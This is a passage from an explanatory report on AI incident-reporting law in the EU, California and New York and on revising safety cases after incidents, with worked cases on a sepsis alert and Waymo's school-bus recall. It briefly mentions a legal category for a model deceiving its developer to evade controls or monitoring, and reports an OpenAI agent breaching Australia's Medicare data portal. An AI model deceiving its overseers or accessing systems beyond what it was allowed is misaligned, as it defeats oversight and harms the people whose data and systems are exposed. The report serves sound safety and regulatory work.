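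MIT uses a different label and classifies only 2 percent of the database's incidents as "pre-deployment". That figure doesn't measure the share of harm that comes from testing. Avride's cars were carrying passengers in Dallas while safety operators still supervised them, so a coder could reasonably call their crashes "post-deployment". The database also normally excludes errors that are confined to a test and have no consequences. The OECD's Avride record lists the industry, the harm, the people affected and the system's task, but doesn't mention the safety operators or testing.

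Without consistent labels, researchers can't easily count crashes in which a safety operator was present, or compare harm during a hospital trial of an AI tool with harm after its wider release. They have to read the original reports. Language models could speed up that reading, but they can't recover facts the reports left out. A person reporting an incident could quickly answer two questions about testing and human decisions.

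### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires some companies to report serious incidents, which it defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to one of the results in the table. The deadlines come from Sidhu and colleagues' summary.

| Result | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
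| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days |
| Breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums, normally counted from when the company learns of the incident. The company must report sooner if it establishes a likely link to its system. The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad enough to include advice that harms someone through another person's decision. Near misses don't count, however serious the harm could have been.

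Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. A provider is usually the company that developed the system. High-risk systems include some used in areas such as recruitment and policing, and some safety components of regulated products. An organization that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider if it identifies a serious incident.

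The article's stated starting date is August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider therefore has to check the amended dates for its type of system.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on draft guidance about the reporting duty and on a standard form. The draft explains what makes an incident serious and how the duty fits with other EU reporting laws. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that comments were due by November 7, 2025, and that the Commission expected its final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026.

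#### Testing in real-world conditions

A system still being tested may not yet be "on the market", so Article 60 of the Act has separate rules for real-world tests of high-risk systems for the listed uses. The provider needs approval for a test plan, and participants must normally give informed consent. Qualified people must supervise the test and be able to disregard or reverse the system's output. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more.

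Providers must also report serious incidents during these tests to the authority under Article 73, and must immediately reduce the danger or suspend the test. For example, these rules would probably cover a new police tool that rated the danger to victims of domestic violence, as VioGén does in Spain. If a woman it rated at low risk was then killed and the rating appeared to have contributed, the provider would have at most ten days to report. The law allows police tests without consent where asking for it would defeat the purpose of the test.

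#### General-purpose models

Chatbots often run on general-purpose models, which have their own rules. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, companies whose models pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes the Commission's separate form for these reports and notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

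*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

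- Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or bodily injury
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

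A developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's deception category includes events that have not yet hurt anyone, which the EU's definition excludes. But most harmful advice, such as a chatbot recommending a poison, falls outside the California law because it does not involve theft of the model or loss of control over it.

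New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version tied reporting to much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

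### Three events under these rules

In each of the following hypothetical cases, someone suffers serious harm, but nobody has stolen a model or lost control of one, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require a report.

| Event | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A test car injures a pedestrian | Vehicle laws and national testing rules apply instead of Article 73 | The company tells NHTSA within five days |
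| A patient is injured after a doctor follows a medical device's advice | The manufacturer tells a national device authority within 15 days, or 10 after a death or an unexpected serious decline in health | The hospital tells the manufacturer within 10 working days; the manufacturer tells the FDA within 30 days |
| A chatbot user has a severe psychological crisis | The developer tells the AI Office if its model poses systemic risk and contributed to the crisis | No report under the laws described here |

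A general AI law doesn't necessarily cover every AI accident. The EU's AI Act, for example, leaves most rules for motor vehicles to separate vehicle laws. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order would normally cover the test car's crash.

Which reporting rules apply to the patient's case depends on what kind of product gave the advice. Article 73 leaves injuries from medical devices to the EU's device rules. If the doctor had asked a general chatbot instead, neither those rules nor the FDA's would normally apply. The AI Office might still receive a report if the underlying model posed systemic risk and its developer learned of the injury.

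The psychological crisis is the hardest case to judge. The Act refers to "health" without saying whether this includes mental health. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does include it, and gives developers 15 days to report, or 10 if the user dies. But the developer must first find that its model contributed, and even a conversation with clear signs of suicidal planning may not show what happened next.

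The user's family or doctor may have to supply that information. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those incidents were technical failures, which monitoring software should detect more easily than a crisis that continues after the user closes the chat.

### The Medicare portal breach

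In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a system that can carry out tasks by itself) breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurance program, Medicare. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

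The delay was at least nine weeks, even if the breach happened on the last day of June and the government heard on the first day of September. That is more than four times the 15 days that California and the EU allow for many incidents. The comparison is rough because legal deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident or its likely cause, not when the incident happens.

Those laws might not have helped Australia anyway. SB 53 would require a report of a data breach without injuries only in unusual circumstances, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. Even then, the report would go to an office in California, while a report under the AI Act would go to European officials. Neither report would necessarily reach the people who ran the portal, who were best placed to check which records the agent had opened, close the security gap and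 warn patients.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looks for lessons in nine safety-critical industries and says there is still little guidance on how to divide responsibilities in AI incident reporting. The Medicare case suggests treating explanation and warning as separate duties, a distinction that a single deadline can obscure. A regulator may be able to wait two weeks for an explanation of what went wrong, but the owner of a breached system needs a warning as soon as the company discovers the breach, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

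## How an incident should change the safety case

A developer that has reported an incident still has to decide whether its own argument for the system's safety holds. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US Defense Department make its confidence in an AI system conditional on further checks, at regular intervals and after particular events. There is less agreement on how to carry out these checks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists when and how to update a safety case after deployment among the questions that still need research. The procedure below combines ordinary safety engineering with lessons from the cases in earlier sections, and is not an official standard.

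### From the incident to the restart

1. Make the system safe. Switch it off, limit where and when it operates, or add supervision, even if nobody knows the cause yet.
2. Preserve the logs, the exact software version and settings, and a record of what the user saw.
3. Reconstruct the events from records that different people or devices made. Treat every first explanation as provisional, including the company's own.
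4. Find each control that should have prevented or limited the harm, and establish whether it worked, failed or never existed.
5. Update the *hazard log*, the maintained list of a system's hazards, their causes, their controls and their current status.
6. Mark every claim in the safety case that the incident shows to be false or doubtful, along with the claims that depend on it.
7. Change the system or the way people use it.
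8. Test whether the change reduces the hazard, and whether it creates a new one.
9. Decide whether to restart, on what conditions, and which measurements would stop the system again.

Preserving evidence is an early step because a software update can destroy it. This is harder when another company supplies the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that suppliers may update a model outside the system owner's control. A hospital that waits a month to investigate a bad answer may no longer be able to run the model version that gave it.

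Marking claims as doubtful is probably the easiest step to skip, because a developer can fix the immediate problem without it. Suppose a test car hits a pedestrian while its operator is looking at a phone, as happened in Tempe. The company could dismiss the operator and keep the claim that operators take over in time, with the same weak evidence behind it. If it marks that claim as doubtful, it also has to reconsider any claims that rely on it, such as the claim that unfinished software is safe enough to test on public roads.

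The same steps should follow a near miss, because a claim in the safety case can be false even if nobody was hurt. Whoever decides on the restart should have the authority to refuse it and should not have designed the fix.

### Finding the control that failed

Engineers long analyzed accidents as chains of broken parts and human errors. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains why this works badly for software. Methods from hardware safety assume that parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause that only a change to the design or something similar will remove. Software can also contribute to an accident even when every component works as intended.

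System-theoretic analysis treats safety as a problem of control. The engineer Nancy Leveson proposed the underlying model, called STAMP, in the early 2000s, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes how to apply it to AI. A *controller*, which can be a person, a program or an organization, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its actions according to its *process model*, its picture of the current situation. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, for example because feedback is missing or the process model is wrong.

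Leveson and a colleague turned the model into a method for finding hazards in advance, called STPA. Rismani and colleagues tried it on three AI systems, including a Dutch tool for predicting sepsis in premature babies. For a hospital sepsis alert, the four steps might go as follows:

- Identify the losses and hazards. The loss is a patient's death or lasting injury, and the hazard is sepsis that nobody is treating.
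- Draw the control diagram. The nurse calls the doctor and the doctor orders treatment. The patient's condition and the alert are their feedback.
- Identify unsafe control actions. One is that the nurse does not call the doctor when a patient has sepsis and no alert has sounded.
- Identify the scenarios that could lead to them. The nurse may believe the software would have sounded an alert, or the software may have had no blood test to work from.

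Leveson developed a related method, called CAST, for accidents that have already happened. The analyst draws the same kind of diagram and asks what each controller was responsible for, what it did, what it knew and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. The controllers include managers and regulators as well as the people closest to the event. In the Kenwood High School case, the analyst would quickly get to the principal, who acted sensibly on information that was 11 minutes out of date.

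These methods show where control was inadequate, but they don't measure how much each weakness contributed. The result also depends on what the analyst counts as part of the system. For example, a hospital's own analyst might leave out the staffing decisions that gave the nurse too many patients to watch.

### How an incident reaches the rest of the argument

The failed control is usually only one part of a safety case. The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, a template from Habli and colleagues, arranges the parts in layers. The claims in the last column are hypothetical.

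| Layer | What developers must show | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected | Patients benefit overall, and no group bears risk without benefit |
| System | Software, people and equipment together keep the risk acceptable | Clinicians catch 90 percent of the cases the alert misses |
| Model | The AI model meets the requirements that the system places on it | The alert misses no more than 10 percent of cases |

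General-purpose models need a separate argument at the lowest layer of the safety case, about what they can do and what restrains them. A hospital that built its alert on a language model might need both kinds of model argument.

Habli and colleagues trace one hazard through the layers in an experimental system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. In 2,160 comparisons, the original model recommended a large change 35 percent of the time, while clinicians had made one 3 percent of the time. The researchers traced this clinical hazard to the model's training and added a penalty:

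$$\lambda \max(|\Delta V| - 0.75,\ 0)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the change in dose, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and increases with the size of the change above that. The researchers also gave the model information about relative changes in dose. After retraining, it recommended a large change 8 percent of the time.

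The researchers found this problem before anyone used the system on patients, but the response to an incident would follow the same steps. It would also include reviewing the higher layers of the safety case. The new rate is still more than twice the clinicians', so the system layer might need a safeguard such as a warning before any large change. The ethics layer would need a new judgment on whether the benefit justifies the remaining risk. The percentages describe recommendations on past cases, so they aren't evidence that patients would have done better.

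An incident can also start at the ethical level, the top of the BIG argument. If a hospital discourages nurses from questioning the software, it limits their autonomy and weakens the human check that the system layer depends on. The model would then have to be more accurate to keep patients equally safe.

### Safety performance indicators

A developer can learn that a claim in the safety case is false before a disaster happens. A *safety performance indicator* is a measured quantity tied to a claim, with a threshold that the developer sets in advance. A result beyond the threshold shows that the claim is false or doubtful. An alert's average accuracy becomes an indicator only when somebody specifies which claim it tests and what value would refute that claim. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend linking safety claims to live measurements.

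Some claims can be disproved without statistics. For example, a single violation disproves the claim that a car always waits for a stopped school bus. Evaluating a claim about a rate requires counts, as in the example of a hypothetical hospital with 500 cases of sepsis a year.

The hospital's safety case claims that its alert misses no more than 10 percent of cases, and that clinicians catch at least 90 percent of those. With $N$ cases, a miss rate $m$ for the alert and a catch rate $c$ for the clinicians, the expected number of cases that nobody detects in time is

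$$U = N \times m \times (1 - c)$$

If both claims are true at their limits, this gives

$$500 \times 0.10 \times (1 - 0.90) = 5$$

Now suppose that clinicians have come to trust the alert's silence and catch only 60 percent of the cases it misses:

$$500 \times 0.10 \times (1 - 0.60) = 20$$

The alert misses 50 patients either way, so the claim about the model is still true, and a test of the software alone would find nothing wrong. But the claim about the clinicians is false, which makes the overall claim of about five undetected cases a year false too.

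The hospital could try to restore the clinicians' checking or make the alert miss fewer cases. To get back to five undetected cases with clinicians at 60 percent, the alert could miss no more than 2.5 percent of cases. Making it that sensitive would probably cause many more false alarms, so the revised safety case would need evidence that staff still respond to the real ones.

#### When the count is higher than expected

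The hospital can't observe these rates directly. It can review the records of patients who deteriorated and count the cases that nobody detected in time. Suppose it finds 12 in a year when it expected five. Under the Poisson model, the probability of 12 or more is

$$P(X \ge 12) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{11} \frac{e^{-5}\,5^k}{k!} \approx 0.005$$

A hospital whose claims were true would get a count this high only about 0.5 percent of the time, so bad luck is a poor explanation. This figure is not the probability that the safety case is right.

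The count also can't show which claim is false. The average would be 12 if the clinicians' catch rate had fallen to 76 percent, or if they still caught 90 percent but the alert now missed 24 percent of cases. The hospital therefore needs a separate indicator for each claim. It should also check that it had about 500 cases, since more infections would raise the expected count.

#### Choosing a threshold for suspension

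A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one lets real problems continue. The table gives the probability that a year's count reaches each threshold, depending on how many missed cases the clinicians actually catch.

| Undetected cases needed to cross the threshold | Clinicians catch 90% (false alarm) | Clinicians catch 80% | Clinicians catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% | 78% | 99.9% |
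| 10 | 3% | 54% | 99.5% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 30% | 98% |

All three thresholds would almost certainly reveal a fall to 60 percent. A fall to 80 percent doubles the number of undetected cases, but a threshold of 12 would usually fail to reveal it within a year. One solution is to investigate at eight cases and suspend the alert at 12. False alarms at eight would then take some staff time but wouldn't deprive patients of the alert.

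Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a hospital group tested 12 separate batches of 500 cases and used a threshold of ten for each, it would have about a 32 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 12 would reduce that chance to about 6 percent.

Suspending the alert could also put patients at risk. If 20 of the 500 cases go undetected with the alert on, but clinicians working without it would miss 10 percent, switching it off would raise the number of missed cases to 50. Suspension would help only if clinicians would miss fewer than 4 percent without the alert. The hospital should estimate that rate before it has to decide whether to suspend the alert, and plan what would replace it. It might instead keep the alert running and require a nurse to check every unflagged patient at fixed times.

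### Waymo's fix for stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has publicly followed several of the nine steps, and its case shows why a fix needs its own test. In Texas, for example, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

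| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys a software release dated August 20 |
| September 22 | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph, then passes a bus with its stop arm out |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an inquiry after a similar event in Atlanta |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent software fix |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
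| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a bus that is loading students |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what others on the road would do. The software could now treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on. The fix made staying stopped a higher priority than getting out of the way.

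Parts of this response were good. Waymo's own monitoring detected the September 22 event, which drew no citation, and its engineers found a specific cause within weeks. A committee then approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. But Waymo was aware of 12 citations for this behavior between September 25 and November 14, while it was investigating and installing the fix, though no collisions resulted.

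#### Whether Waymo should have stopped

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when the company announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

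Waymo had an argument for continuing. It told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. If that is right, taking them off the road for eight hours a day might lead passengers to ride in more dangerous cars. Human drivers also pass the district's buses illegally just over 7,000 times a year.

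These figures don't resolve the district's complaint. Waymo could have a good average over all driving and still have a poor record around school buses, and the 7,000 violations by all human drivers can't be compared with Waymo's few dozen unless we know how often each encountered a stopped bus. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, roughly estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's record on these violations was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Koopman also points out that Waymo had milder options than a shutdown, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

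#### Why violations continued

The district counted five violations after Waymo told it on November 5 that updates were in place. Those alone don't show that the fix failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until November 17. The later violations are better evidence. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transportation director said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the total had reached 24.

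A test like this can reveal an obvious fault, but it can't show that violations have become rare. By the rule of three, showing that a car fails fewer than once in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. To reach that number, two cars would have had to complete an encounter about every ten seconds. A test with parked buses in an empty lot also leaves out the traffic that had confused the software.

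In at least one later case, a different control failed. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on January 12. It then sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

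In this incident, a human assistant gave the advice and the software acted on it, the reverse of the usual roles. The car had already taken the safe action, and a single wrong answer was enough to undo it. The NTSB has not said why the assistant was wrong. The video may have been unclear, the assistant may have been careless, or the question may have lacked enough context. Each cause would need a different remedy, and reversing the August software change would address none of them.

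Waymo's fix targeted one cause, but the hazard is a car passing a stopped school bus for any reason. If a hazard log listed only the August defect, Waymo could mark the problem as solved in November. Listing the hazard itself would keep the entry open until Waymo also had evidence about the remote assistants.

#### The new inquiry

NHTSA's inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will assess the fix and the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. It has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Opening an inquiry does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

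Most violations came after the fix, but that doesn't mean they became more frequent, because the period before it was shorter. If there had been ten violations in the eight weeks before the fix and 15 in the 16 weeks after, the weekly rate would have fallen by a quarter. It would still be false to claim that the fix had solved the problem.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but citations depend on somebody recording the violation. All of Austin's buses have had enforcement cameras since 2024, while reports from Atlanta depend on observers, according to Koopman. Schools also close in the summer. A more useful indicator would be violations per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses, which Waymo could calculate from its own recordings.

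#### Which claims the violations undermine

Koopman asks whether the behavior was old or new, because each answer damages a different part of the safety case. If it was old, Waymo's monitoring had missed it or the company had not acted on it. If it was new, the company's testing had failed to catch a dangerous change, and miles driven on earlier software would then be weaker evidence that the current version is safe.

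Waymo's filing supports the second answer, since it dates the behavior to the August release. When NHTSA opened its first inquiry in October 2025, it thought similar incidents had likely happened earlier, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. NHTSA did not say how much earlier, so this may not contradict Waymo. If Waymo's account is right, the claim that most needs revision is that its tests catch dangerous changes before release.

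### Stopping rules and bystanders in trials

Waymo and the school district had no agreed rule on when the cars should stop operating. The developer should write such a rule before a trial begins, because a team with a deadline will find reasons to explain an incident away. Some events should stop the trial at once, such as a death or the failure of a safeguard that the whole trial depends on. Others, such as the undetected sepsis cases, should stop it when they reach a set number.

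If the developer restarts the incident count with each new version, a frequently updated system may never reach the limit in the stopping rule. It is safer to add up incidents of the same kind across versions. Evidence that the system is safe, however, should come mainly from the current version, since an update can invalidate earlier test results. Both rules are deliberately stricter on the developer.

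People near a test car cannot agree to take part in the trial the way passengers or patients can. The BIG argument requires developers to eliminate arrangements in which a group bears risk but gets no benefit. Children boarding a school bus are close to that position when a robotaxi passes. A company cannot ask every child's parents for consent, but it can agree in advance with a school district on which incidents would suspend service near buses, and for how long.

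Such an agreement could give a local body too much power over a technology that may save lives elsewhere. Limiting the agreement to particular hours or streets would reduce that risk. Koopman suggests that states consider something like the points system for human drivers, which would force a company to suspend operations or avoid certain situations after repeated dangerous violations. That would also spare each school district from negotiating alone.

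### Evidence for the human check

For systems that give advice, the preserved records have to cover the person as well as the software, including what the person saw and how long they had to respond. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a doctor overlooked a warning or never received one.

The claim that people catch the software's errors needs its own evidence, and that evidence can expire when the software improves. Suppose the hospital fixes its alert so that it misses 5 percent of cases instead of 10. Automation complacency then lowers the clinicians' catch rate to 60 percent:

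$$500 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.60) = 10$$

The updated model is twice as good, but the number of patients who go undetected is double what the original safety case allowed. A hospital that tested only the model would record the update as an improvement. The hospital should measure the clinicians' catch rate again after every substantial change, including changes to the display, and again some months later, when habits have had time to form.

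### Psychological harm in the safety case

Engineers have severity scales for physical harm, from a minor injury to several deaths. Khlaaf gives an example that classes "physical or mental injuries to multiple people" as "critical". A developer could extend this into a full scale for psychological harm, from distress that lasts for weeks, to illness that needs treatment, to a suicide attempt or death.

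The scale is hard to apply because people judge mental states differently. In OpenAI's tests, clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable. Two reviewers should therefore rate each incident independently, and the hazard log should record both ratings instead of an average, which would hide any disagreement.

The log should also include harm to human supervisors. Fearnley and colleagues observe that safety researchers study overload and fatigue mainly because a tired or overloaded pilot may crash, and argue that such harms matter in their own right. On that view, a content reviewer's lasting distress is an incident even if the reviewer made every decision correctly.

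Psychological harm can also appear long after its cause. As an illustration, suppose that a chatbot harms some users, and that the delay before the harm becomes visible follows an exponential distribution with an average of six months, or 26 weeks. The share that a developer would find within four weeks is

$$1 - e^{-4/26} \approx 0.14$$

A clean result after four weeks would therefore be weak evidence that harm had fallen, because about 86 percent of the harm would not yet be visible. Following users for a year would find about 86 percent of it. Few developers will delay a fix that long, so they also need faster indicators, such as how often the chatbot endorses a delusion in test conversations. These indicators measure the hazard, but only the later follow-up can show whether the harm has fallen too, so the restart decision should remain provisional until then.

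### Whether safety cases work

All of this assumes that a safety case is worth revising. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists several published criticisms, including poor guidance, a tendency toward confirmation bias and difficulty expressing uncertainty. Confirmation bias is a danger because the people who write a safety case set out to show that the system is safe, so they may collect favorable tests and treat an incident as an exception.

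*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for reforming the method, acknowledges the problem. It describes outside review as a good defense, but one that is usually occasional and comes mostly toward the end. It would therefore require the safety case's writers to search for *defeaters*, reasons the argument might be wrong, and to document them as carefully as hazards. The writers can also produce a *countercase*, a full argument that the system is unsafe. For the sepsis alert, an obvious defeater is that clinicians may stop checking patients when no alert sounds.

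This helps, but the developer's own employees may not try very hard to defeat their employer's argument. Thresholds set in advance are a stronger protection if someone outside the team can see the results. If a hospital had committed to suspending the system after 12 undetected cases but kept using it past that point, it would have to explain why publicly.

The lack of proof that safety cases work is harder to answer. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) relays two explanations from the researchers Sujan and Habli. Industries mostly use safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, so there are too few accidents to compare. Practice also varies so much between industries that it is hard to define what a study would test. These explain the missing evidence, but neither is a reason to believe that the method works.

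Safety cases may be less effective for AI, because classical ones assume a stable system with known ways of failing. Lee and colleagues argue that developers often discover what a modern AI model can do only after training it, and that its behavior can change with a new prompt or setting. They propose continually updating the case, which keeps it more current but makes it more expensive, and the benefit is still unproven.

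The shortage of accidents is less of an obstacle for advisory systems, however, because a group of large hospitals may see thousands of sepsis cases a year. Researchers could randomly assign some hospitals to maintain a safety case for their sepsis alert, with thresholds and a duty to revise it, while the others kept their usual oversight. They could then compare how many cases went undetected and how quickly each group noticed when its clinicians had stopped checking.
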